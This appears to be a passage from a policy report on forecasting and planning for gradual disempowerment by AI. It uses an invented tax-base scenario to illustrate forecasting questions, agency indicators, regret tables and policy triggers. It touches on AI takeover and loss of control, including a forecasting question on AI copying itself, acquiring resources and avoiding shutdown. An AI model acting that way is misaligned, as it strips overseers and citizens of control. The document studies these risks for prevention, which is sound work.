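A writer can repair the question in six steps. For the tax-base case, with year 0 in 2030 as in the backcast, they might look like this:

| Step | Choice |
|---|---|
| Concept | Voters can change what the state spends money on |
| Observable part | The winning party's promised spending change appears in its first budget |
| Data source | The party's manifesto and the budget that parliament passes |
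| Threshold | At least half of the promised change |
| Date | The first budget after the 2046 election |
| Fallback rule | The audit office decides if the documents are unclear, and the question is void if the party made no such promise |

Most of the meaning is lost between the first two rows, because the concept is about what voters could do and a budget shows only what the government did. If voters are content and the budget stays the same, nobody can tell whether they could have changed it. Tying the question to a promise helps because it picks out a case in which voters asked for a change.

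Here are three finished questions for the case:

1. Will taxes on labour, including social contributions, supply less than 40% of the state's tax revenue in 2042, according to the statistics office's first annual accounts for that year? If the office has changed its definitions, the audit office will recalculate the share using those of 2030.
2. On 31 December 2046, will the benefit office employ fewer than 40% as many case officers with the legal power to overturn an automated ruling as it did on 31 December 2037, in full-time equivalents? The source is its annual report or, failing that, its payroll.
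3. If the party that leads the government after the 2046 election promised to raise or cut any department's budget by at least 10%, will its first budget make at least half of the largest such change? The audit office will settle disputes, and the question is void if there was no such promise.

The revenue question is the easiest to settle and the furthest from the concern. A "yes" wouldn't show whether AI profits or consumption taxes had replaced the lost revenue, or whether the new payers had gained any leverage. The staffing question counts an officer who never overturns a ruling the same as one who does so every week. The budget question comes closest to the concern, but a recession could lead a government to break a promise it had the power to keep. A worse flaw is that the question becomes void if parties stop promising changes that AI companies oppose, which is the future it was supposed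 to detect. It should therefore be paired with a companion question on how many parties made such promises.

Forecasters already answer questions of the first kind. In Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the median forecasts for the change in overall US employment are +1% for 2027, −0.5% for 2030 and −4% for 2035. These help estimate how quickly a wage-tax base might shrink, but they don't measure what voters could still change.

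### Finding questions worth asking

People may still learn little about a risk from the answer to a precise question. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding more useful questions. The researchers, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly change their estimate. Most worked through three dates, looking for a stronger warning sign at each. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch is an event that may or may not happen and each path ends in a revised probability.

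The interviewees supplied topics, and the institute's staff turned them into 75 questions. For each topic, the staff considered several versions and looked for ways a question could resolve "yes" even if the expert's scenario hadn't happened, or "no" even if it had. They also adjusted thresholds that made one answer almost certain.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much someone expects the answer to change their mind. Suppose an indicator has a 20% chance of occurring, and the risk is 30% if it occurs and 5% if it doesn't. The risk before anyone knows the answer is

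0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

The answer will either raise the estimate by 20 points or lower it by 5, so the expected shift is

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points

This is the expected size of the change, whether up or down. The expected rise and fall are 4 points each, and they cancel out because anyone who expects to be more worried after hearing the answer should be more worried already.

A more dramatic indicator can be much less informative. If the risk is again 10%, an event that would raise it to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening has an expected shift of 1.6 points. The maximum is 18 points, the expected shift from an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would occur, so the indicator in the first example achieves 44% of that.

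McCaslin and colleagues used a different measure, from information theory, in which the uncertainty in a probability *p* is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The indicator in the first example reduces this uncertainty from 0.469 to an expected 0.405, which is about 14% of the maximum possible reduction. Their percentages therefore look low compared with the expected shift, even for a good question.

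Eight superforecasters first considered every question for about a minute each, while five people familiar with the experts' views stood in for the experts. This first round cut the list to 13 questions, including two popular ones from forecasting platforms. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each, and 11 experts answered three or six chosen at random. In the superforecasters' judgment, the interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' most popular AI questions.

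That is encouraging, but it depends on eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds. The quick filter also predicted the experts' later ratings poorly. For example, one question chosen at random from the bottom half as a check came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

### The "administrative disempowerment" question

The top-ranked question for 2030 in both groups has a name that suggests gradual disempowerment. It began with an expert's description of a "warning shot" in which "lots of people are locked out of control of their own destiny" by AI in some important administrative domain, such as through a blacklist. The expert added that this would cause significant harm and that the response would be insufficient. The finished question resolves "yes" if at least one of the following happens by 2030:

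| Area | What AI systems must do in one country |
|---|---|
| Assets | Keep at least 1% of the population from all or "a non-trivial fraction" of their financial assets, or domestic entities from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP, for a year or more |
| Voting | Prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from participating in a national election |
| Movement | Restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least 3 months |
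| Internet | Restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for at least 3 months |
| Housing or work | Legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or employment for at least 1 year |

The thresholds are specific, and the question gives comparisons for some of them, such as the about 2.5% of the US voting-age population who can't vote because of felony convictions. But a clairvoyant would still have to ask what a "non-trivial fraction" is, and whether AI is "responsible" for a ban that it recommended and an official approved. The question also drops the insufficient response, so a country that promptly compensated everyone would count.

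All five conditions describe people being shut out of something, which is the larger problem for slow risks. In the tax-base case, citizens can vote, travel, go online and spend their money throughout, so the question would resolve "no" even in year 20.

On average, McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters gave the question a 16% chance of resolving "yes", and the five experts who answered it gave 37%. If it did resolve "yes", the superforecasters would multiply their estimates of the chance of extinction by an average of 13.4, and the experts by 1.9. One superforecaster accounts for nearly all of the 13.4 average. This person thought a "yes" only 0.5% likely but would then raise the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, while the other seven on average wouldn't change their estimates. The differences between questions in the ranking weren't statistically significant.

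The ranking also measured relevance to extinction, so even a much higher score wouldn't make this a good indicator of gradual disempowerment. Someone could repeat the interviews with a different final outcome, but would first have to write a question about lost influence that passes the clairvoyance test.

### Two camps and a question for 2030

The institute also tried to find questions that would bring opposing camps together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. In 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks debating AI risk with 11 concerned experts. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates gave reasons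 other than the debate.

The two groups looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

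The result doesn't make the debate a failure because, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out in its summary, people who could name one question that would largely settle their argument would probably disagree less already. Several questions together might also resolve more of the disagreement than one. But the result is a reason not to expect much from near-term indicators. The near-term economic effects of AI, which people often discuss, were among the weaker ones.

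Slow risks probably make the problem worse, because observing a trend can't bring the two groups closer together if both expected it. Participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. If labour taxes fell to 50% of revenue in 2035, someone who expects displacement in 2450 would have little reason to change their mind, and someone who expects it in 2045 might already have predicted the fall.

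A more useful question would test the link that the two camps dispute. Both might accept that AI profits will replace wages as a source of revenue, but disagree about whether governments will then ignore their citizens. Researchers could ask whether, in the ten countries whose labour-tax share falls most between 2030 and 2035, public-sector strikes win concessions less often during that period than in the previous five years. They would have to define a concession, and five years may be too short, but a clear answer should change views in both camps. Precursors found by backcasting are a good source of such questions.

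Rosenberg and colleagues' definition of catastrophe also excluded the risk at issue here, because it required either extinction or a collapse in population or output lasting at least a million years. A rich society whose citizens had permanently lost control would not count as a catastrophe.

### When no data series has the answer

When a concept can't be measured, a question writer can ask a panel to judge it. McCaslin and colleagues did this often. One of their questions requires that AI cause over a million deaths and that experts then judge that the world's response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. Another would resolve "yes" if the researcher Joe Carlsmith was at least 90% confident that an AI fitted his own definition of an advanced, planning system.

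Panels preserve more of the original concept, but forecasters then have to predict how the panel will rule as well as what will happen. Organisers can reduce this problem by fixing in advance how panellists are chosen, how the question is worded and what majority is required. Panellists' standards may also shift over time, so that in 2050 they regard as normal what people in 2030 would have called a loss. One remedy would be to give them files on budget decisions from both years, with dates and other clues to the year removed, and ask in which cases voters' wishes made a difference.

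In reciprocal scoring, organisers score people on how well they guess a separate panel's median, so they don't have to wait to see what happens. If group A predicts group B's median estimate of a loss of leverage by 2050, the organisers can pay out next week. When people don't know what the others will answer, their best strategy may be to study the evidence and assume the others will do the same.

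Scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts can reward conformity. A forecaster scored against the adversarial collaboration's concerned group would have done well by answering 20%, and one scored against the sceptics by answering 0.12%, without knowing anything about AI. A well-known published estimate could have a similar effect. Using groups with mixed views helps with the first problem but not with the influence of a published estimate. The scores are therefore better evidence of what careful people believe than of the actual risk.

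Forecasters can also break a distant question into a chain of nearer ones. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of questions that give early indications of which scenario is emerging. For the tax-base case, the questions might be whether parliament postpones a right to human decisions in 2033, whether the benefit office stops hiring case officers by 2037, and whether AI companies are the largest political donors by 2039. People who disagree can then compare their reasoning question by question. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities.

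Combining indicators risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose one indicator raises the risk from 10% to 30%, as in the earlier example. A second indicator of the same strength would raise it to 62% if it were independent evidence, but would leave it at 30% if it always accompanied the first. McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by asking superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to four questions. If all four resolved badly, the superforecasters' probability of extinction would be about 11 times as high. Multiplying their separate average updates for the four questions would have made it about 1,400 times as high, which is far above 100%.

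### Counting the people in a decision

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux asks how people would know if they were starting to lose their agency. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon propose an indicator of this loss in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. They call a coalition decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, and a decisive coalition minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. They propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and membership of the minimal ones.

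Suppose a five-member board in the tax-base case decides benefit appeals by majority vote, and the government gradually replaces members with AI systems. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are always ten:

| Board | All-human coalitions | All-AI coalitions | Average human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 humans, 2 AI systems | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 2 humans, 3 AI systems | 0 | 1 | 40% |

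The average falls steadily with each replacement, but the third replacement reverses who can decide alone. The number and size of the coalitions don't change. A government that recorded only the human share could easily miss the reversal, which is a good reason to track the coalitions' composition as well.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking these measures over time and setting minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions. They identify three ways people lose agency: fewer people take part in decisions, AI systems gain decision-making power, or AI controls which options reach the people who decide. The third is the hardest to count. In year 20 of the tax-base case, parliament still passes the budget by a majority of human votes, so a simple count would classify every coalition as entirely human. But if members can only accept the AI system's draft, the system arguably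 belongs in every coalition. Deciding whether to include it requires the kind of judgment the indicator was supposed to replace, in this case about whether parliament could realistically write another budget.

The human share can also be high when most citizens have no say. If five executives of AI companies could dictate the budget, their coalition would be 100% human. The model's end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything, could describe rule by a small group of people. The indicator would work best for routine decisions with formal rules, such as benefit rulings, where auditors could sample cases and check whose agreement each decision needed. It is less suited to measuring the leverage people get from paying taxes or threatening to strike, because those people don't vote on the decision.

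### The record so far

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly been too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The early date doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but Todd, who joined the panel in 2025, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at only 7%. The question was also ambiguous, since some panellists counted any meaningful help as "substantial" and others set a much stricter standard.

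Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.

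There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. Its median forecast for a hacking test was 20 points too low. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on its measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

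The most relevant result for structural risk, which Todd mentions only briefly, is that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Their errors were mainly about what AI could do and how much its makers would earn. Their accuracy about the economy is weak support for trusting them on institutions, because predicting little change over a year or two is easy. But the results do show that someone can be badly wrong about the technology and still right about its effects on society so far, or the reverse.

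The forecasting record also doesn't show whether to trust superforecasters or domain experts on long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from an earlier tournament, all of which had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress. Their short-term scores therefore can't settle their wide disagreement about extinction in that tournament. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, the scores would have covered only events within three years.

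AI may make large sets of questions cheaper to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems now probably match superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.8 for the best AI systems and 68.9 for superforecasters, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Harford also argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from doing it, and cites research by Tetlock and colleagues which found that taking part in tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. If a treasury buys its forecasts from an AI system, its officials don't get practice in questioning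 their own assumptions.

### When a proxy replaces the concern

A fair objection is that measurable proxies replace the concern that prompted them. The expert behind the "administrative disempowerment" question described people losing control of their destiny, but forecasters estimated frozen accounts and travel bans. A government could also improve an indicator without changing anything important. For example, if it had to keep a human in every benefit decision, it could hire clerks to approve each AI ruling with a click. A question's popularity doesn't correct for this either. Of the AI questions that McCaslin and colleagues classified on forecasting platforms, nearly half concerned faster progress and only 7% concerned harms from AI, compared with 20% of the questions from their interviews.

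But leaving the concern unmeasured also causes problems. People who agree that "humans are losing influence" may disagree about every case and may not find out until someone asks them for a threshold. Without a question fixed in advance, believers can also claim that any new AI product confirms the concern, and sceptics can claim that any election refutes it.

The objection is strongest when one number stands in for the whole concept, and it weakens if question writers publish the ways the two could diverge. McCaslin and colleagues' search for misleading "yes" and "no" answers is a practical way to find these cases. For the revenue question, the writer would note that citizens could lose their leverage while the labour-tax share stayed above 40%, if AI companies had bought influence by other means. Citizens could also keep their leverage while the share fell to 20%, if courts and elections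 still worked. If forecasters think either outcome is likely, a second question should be added before anyone attaches a policy trigger to the first.

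## Choosing policies that hold up across many futures

A government worried about gradual disempowerment may have to act before anyone can settle the forecasting questions. Lempert and colleagues proposed robust decision making for such deep uncertainty. Analysts using this approach look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of a large set of simulated futures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as making better decisions without first having to make better predictions.

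### Testing policies until they fail

Lempert and colleagues sort the ingredients of a decision under four headings. For the tax-base case, they might look like this:

| Heading | Tax-base case |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties outside the government's control | How fast AI replaces workers, and how easily AI companies can move abroad |
| Policies | Wait, reform early, or limit what officials may delegate to AI |
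| Relations between policies, uncertainties and outcomes | A simulation of revenue, delegation and citizens' leverage |
| Measures of success | Living standards, and whether voters can still change the budget |

The analyst tests every policy in every future, picks out the futures where a promising policy does badly, and works out what those futures have in common. The analyst then revises the policy and tests it again until the remaining failures seem acceptable or time runs out.

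Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. They began with 16 policies, each of which sped up the reduction of pollution per unit of output by a set amount. One policy with a mild speed-up did well in three futures adapted from a well-known set of narrative scenarios, so planners who tested it only against those three would have called it robust. Over a wider range of futures, it did very badly wherever economic growth far outpaced the fall in pollution per unit of output, at least on a measure that included worldwide environmental quality. The other 15 policies also each failed badly in some futures.

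The team then tried adaptive policies, which change in response to events. The most promising one set ten-year pollution targets, adjusted its measures every year to meet them, and relaxed the targets if they became too expensive. It did well in most futures because it didn't commit the government to one level of effort for a century.

### Describing where a policy fails

A list of several hundred failed runs is hard for a minister to use, so scenario discovery uses an algorithm to search the runs for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share. The resulting scenario is unusual because it describes a whole region of futures and nobody had to think of it in advance.

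Two numbers indicate how well the conditions describe the failures. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, defines coverage as the share of all the cases of interest that fall inside the region, and density as the share of cases inside the region that are of interest. Suppose an analyst runs the waiting policy in 1,000 invented futures and it fails in 200:

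| Region | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour taxes fall by more than 3 points a year | 300 | 170 | 85% | 57% |
| The same, and AI companies can easily move abroad | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |

The first region includes most of the failures but also many futures in which waiting works. The second is a more reliable sign of trouble but misses 80 failures. An analyst can usually improve both numbers by adding more complicated conditions, but this makes the description harder to use. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* works through an example with 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. The first region the algorithm finds has a density of 100% and a coverage of 51%, but it restricts six variables at once, more than most ministers would remember.

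Density depends on which futures the analyst chose to run, so it isn't a probability. If waiting fails in 80% of the runs inside a region, its chance of failing there could be higher or lower than 80%.

### A regret table

The tax-base case can be worked through by hand with three policies and three possible futures. The government could wait. It could reform early by giving citizens a legal right to a human decision and training enough officials to provide one. Or it could strictly limit what officials may delegate to AI. In the three futures, AI spreads slowly, makes workers more productive, or replaces them.

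The scores below are invented. They run from 0 to 100 and combine living standards with citizens' say over the state. The number in brackets is the policy's regret, which is the best score any policy gets in that future minus the policy's own score.

| Policy | Slow spread | AI complements workers | AI replaces workers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 90 (0) | 85 (0) | 10 (60) | 60 |
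| Early reform | 80 (10) | 80 (5) | 55 (15) | 15 |
| Strict limits | 60 (30) | 50 (35) | 70 (0) | 35 |

Early reform performs nearly as well as the best policy in each of the three futures, and its largest regret is a quarter of the largest regret from waiting. A government that knew which future was coming would choose a different policy, because early reform isn't the best in any of them.

Lempert and colleagues also score policies by several sets of values, because people disagree about what counts as success. Suppose some officials care only about living standards. Across three futures, they score waiting at 90, 85 and 80, early reform at 80, 80 and 75, and strict limits at 60, 50 and 40. For them, waiting is best in every future, but early reform scores at most 10 points lower, so they might accept it as a compromise with colleagues who fear a 60-point loss. They would find strict limits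 much harder to accept, because those score 30 to 40 points below waiting.

When policies are chosen by the smallest largest regret, adding an option that the rule rejects can still change which policy is chosen. Suppose someone adds a total ban on AI to the table, with scores of 0, 0 and 100. Its largest regret is 90, so it would not be chosen. But it raises the best score in the replacement future from 70 to 100, which raises early reform's largest regret to 45 and leaves that of strict limits at 35. The rule now selects strict limits, although nothing about either policy has changed. Lempert and colleagues list other problems with the rule, including that it is sensitive to very unlikely disasters and easy for participants to manipulate. They therefore look for policies with low regret across many futures and investigate the remaining failures.

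Regret can also hide a bad outcome. In one of the worst futures for the team's adaptive policy, that policy scored −10% on their measure of the human condition, and even the best alternative scored −2%. If every policy scored 5 in some future of the tax-base case, every policy would have zero regret there. An analyst should report the scores next to the regrets, and treat a future where every policy fails as a reason to look for new policies.

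### How likely must it be to matter?

The government still can't decide from the table alone whether to give up 5 or 10 points in the milder futures as insurance against replacement, because that depends partly on how likely replacement is.

Let *p* be the probability that AI replaces workers, and suppose that slow spread is twice as likely as AI that complements them. Waiting then scores an average of 88.3 across the two milder futures, and early reform scores 80. Their overall averages are

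Waiting: 88.3(1 − p) + 10p

Early reform: 80(1 − p) + 55p

The two are equal when *p* is about 16%. Above that, early reform is better on average, and it remains better than strict limits until *p* reaches about 61%. As with the legal guarantee costed earlier, officials only have to agree on whether the probability lies between 16% and 61%, not on its exact value.

The 2-to-1 weighting is also a guess, but it matters little, because the lower threshold stays between 10% and 18% however the analyst divides the remaining probability between the two milder futures. Early reform's score of 55 in the replacement future matters much more. If the true score were 25, replacement would have to be about 36% likely before early reform beat waiting, and strict limits would have the smallest worst-case regret. The government would probably learn more from studying whether a legal right to a human decision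 still works when few people have jobs than from refining its forecast of job losses.

Lempert and colleagues did the same calculation on a larger scale. Their adaptive policy had high regret in 51 of 2,278 futures. They found the policy that did best in those 51 and calculated how likely the failures would have to be to justify switching to it. Each failing future would need to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, giving the 51 a combined probability of roughly 18%. No expert could confidently state the true probability, but it is easier to argue about whether one group of futures is that likely than to assign probabilities to dozens of uncertain variables.

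### Pathways, triggers and lead times

A government making plans for the next twenty years can switch policies along the way. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method for planning when to switch. For each policy, planners estimate the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goals, then list the policies that could replace it. They draw the result as something like a metro map, with policies as lines and transfer stations where the government can switch. Some policies stop meeting their goals early, and choosing one can rule out another.

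To use the map, planners choose signposts, which are indicators they watch, and triggers, which are the indicator values at which an agreed action starts. A trigger has to come well before the old policy fails because the new one takes time to prepare.

Suppose waiting stops being acceptable in the tax-base case once labour taxes fall to 40% of revenue, and reform takes six years to legislate, staff and put into practice. The trigger is then

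trigger = failure level + annual fall × lead time

If the share falls 2 points a year, the trigger is 40 + 2 × 6 = 52%. The share reaches 52% in year 4, and a reform started then is ready in year 10, just as the share reaches 40%. If the share falls 4 points a year, the trigger is 64%. The state starts at 60%, so it is already too late. The share would reach 40% in year 5, a year before even an immediate reform could be ready. Starting immediately is fast enough only if the share falls by no more than about 3.3 points a year.

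If the fall might be faster than that, the government can still shorten the lead time by drafting the law and training the instructors now, without committing to the full reform. If that cut the remaining work to two years, the trigger for a 4-point fall would drop from 64% to 48%. This preparation can therefore be worth paying for even if the government never adopts the reform.

The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from tidal floods, uses pathways of this kind. The agency monitors indicators such as sea level and reviews the timing of major works. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The Dutch Delta Programme plans flood protection and freshwater supply in a similar way.

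Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers can also pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices or leave them to somebody else. A simple check is whether the plan specifies a trigger, an action and the person who must take it, which a promise to "keep the situation under review" does not.

### RAND's proposed triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare without waiting for agreement on probabilities. As examples of policy triggers, they suggest that planners revise any assumption that advanced AI is far away when AI systems can autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

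Whether AI has met the first trigger depends partly on how strictly someone reads it. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the trigger doesn't specify how reliably agents must complete projects lasting weeks, or how much human direction "autonomously" allows.

The second trigger is harder to judge. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research, but there is no agreed way to calculate that share, so two well-informed people could put it on opposite sides of 50%. Sarma and colleagues recommend that labs develop standard measures of how far AI has automated their research. A government would need such measures before it could rely on this trigger.

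Both triggers start a reassessment rather than a specific action, so they are closer to signposts with numerical thresholds. Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires". They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They expect people to dispute the importance of each new threshold when AI crosses it, and think indicators are more useful for organising regular assessments than as trip wires.

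That caution is reasonable when nobody knows what the right response will be, but less persuasive when the response is clear and takes years to prepare. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about employment. They suggest that governments can time their help for workers by watching layoffs and wages, but say that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and portable benefits take years of legislation and administration. Governments would have to start building them before the layoffs appeared.

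Both triggers also measure what AI can do, but a loss of influence depends on how institutions use it. In the tax-base case, AI could pass both triggers in year 0, before the labour-tax share had moved. The triggers could still help a treasury estimate how fast the share will fall. If passing them persuaded officials to expect a fall of 4 points a year instead of 2, the labour-tax share that triggers reform would rise from 52% to 64%. The treasury would then learn that it was late in starting reform while its own revenue figures still looked normal.

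### Planning for what a government must be able to do

Defence and emergency planners already use capability-based planning, in which they consider a range of crises and work out what a government would need to be able to do in each. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this method to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They argue that governments usually rank risks by likelihood and prepare for the most likely, which can leave them with the wrong plan. Pandemic flu was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

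Mengesha and colleagues built about 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They used a small morphological table for each class to include varied futures and not just the ones they thought likely. They then listed 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a model's access to computing power. For each capability and scenario, they asked whether the capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated its effectiveness and side effects.

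A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. It might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing harm, or those that matter most in the worst cases. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If further ratings confirm this, governments could start on both before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But the team had rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and says it considers the results tentative.

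Even without probabilities, a set of scenarios can give some futures too much weight, because the more scenarios of one kind it contains, the more important the capabilities for that kind will seem. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of 15 American national planning scenarios, where having 12 about terrorism skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

The pilot has a more basic limitation when applied to gradual disempowerment. Where possible, Mengesha and colleagues chose scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harms, because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins. The tax-base case has neither. In "Winning the AGI Race", a scenario about concentration of power, none of the rated capabilities was indispensable. The team suggests that either their list is missing a capability or the problem doesn't call for an emergency response. The second explanation would also fit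 a slow loss of influence. The framework also doesn't specify triggers, so a government could use it to decide what to have ready, but not when to fund it.

An analyst could adapt the method by replacing crises with stages of a slow decline. In the tax-base case, the government would need to be able to write a budget without AI, rule on benefit claims by hand, and replace an AI supplier without interrupting payments. It could test each of these abilities once a year, whether or not anyone agreed that citizens were losing leverage.

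Few studies, if any, have fully applied any of these methods to AI's slow effects on society. Mengesha and colleagues write that capability-based planning "has yet to be applied seriously to AI", and their own study is a pilot about emergencies. Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery* lists applications mostly in climate and water. Planners in those fields have physical models and decades of measurements, which analysts of citizens' leverage lack.

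### Where the methods could break down

All the futures in a robustness analysis come from a model and share its assumptions. If the model for the tax-base case assumes that governments neglect citizens who don't fund them, 10,000 runs will vary the speed of the loss, but the loss will have the same cause in every run, so a policy that passes them all may look far safer than it is.

Lempert and colleagues reply that a model used this way only has to produce futures varied enough to challenge the policy, not predict anything, and that including a few impossible futures is safer than omitting one that matters. They also asked a group of RAND experts to invent surprises that might make their policy fail. The experts suggested a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in a virtual world and cares about nothing familiar to its ancestors. When the team added the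 breakthrough and reran the analysis, switching policies was justified if each future in which the policy failed was at least about five times as likely as the others, down from nearly ten times. The policy still held up, but Lempert and colleagues concede that the experts could probably have made it fail with more time or a more flexible model.

Changing the model's equations is therefore more important than adding runs. For the tax-base case, the analyst could build one version on Kulveit and colleagues' argument and another on Jedlička's argument that falling leverage provokes resistance. A policy that does well in both has passed a harder test, though both versions could omit the same cause.

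Gradual drift creates a different problem, because the 40% failure level in the tax-base case is a judgment. Engineers can calculate the water level at which a river will overtop a wall, but nothing visible happens when labour taxes fall from 41% of revenue to 39%. Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action. The figures are also noisy and late. Suppose the treasury uses a three-year average to avoid reacting to a single recession, and the statistics office publishes each year's figure a year late. If the share fell by 2 points a year, the published average would still be 56% when the true share reached the 52% trigger, so the treasury would have to act when the published average reached 56%.

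A threshold can be useful without marking a natural boundary. Speed limits are somewhat arbitrary too, but they settle in advance what drivers and police would otherwise argue about at the roadside. Parliament could agree on 52% in year 0, when nobody knows exactly who will benefit from a delay, and set a review date in case the indicator turns out to be poor. This works only if members accept that the number is a convention and don't reopen the debate when the share gets close to it.

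The most serious difficulty is that the institutions expected to respond may be losing the ability to do so. People in 2050 will presumably still want to keep the Thames out of London, and floods don't reduce engineers' ability to build defences. In the tax-base case, however, the officials who must carry out the reform are losing their skills. Suppose each year of delay adds half a year to the reform. If the government starts at the 52% trigger in year 4, the reform takes eight years and finishes in year 12, when the share has already fallen to 36%. To finish in time, the government would have to start during year 2, at about 55%. Mengesha and colleagues' ratings have a similar weakness because they assume a generally competent government.

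Planners can partly allow for this by treating the government's own capacity as a signpost and moving the trigger earlier as it declines. They can also make the reform the default, with a law passed in year 0 that would start it automatically when the share reaches 55% unless parliament votes to stop it. AI companies that opposed the reform would then have to win a public vote in parliament, whereas under an ordinary plan they would only need parliament to do nothing. A later parliament could still repeal the law, so it protects citizens best if it takes effect while they can still vote out the members who would repeal it.

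## How government foresight reports treat gradual change

A government is unlikely to set triggers for a slow loss of influence unless its officials have considered the possibility. The UK and Canada have published scenarios for the future of AI, which give some idea of what their officials have considered.

The UK has produced two sets of scenarios. The first, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, dates from 2023, but the Government Office for Science didn't publish it until April 2025. The second followed in June 2026. Canada's scenarios come from a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, ran it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people attended, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Two CIGI researchers wrote the report, *AI National Security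 Scenarios*, and the opinions in it are their own, so it is only partly official.

| | UK, first set | UK, second set | Canadian workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | GO-Science | GO-Science, with two other government bodies | Privy Council Office and CIGI |
| Date | Made in 2023, published in 2025 | June 2026 | Workshop in 2025, report in 2026 |
| Horizon | 2030 | 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | 2030 |
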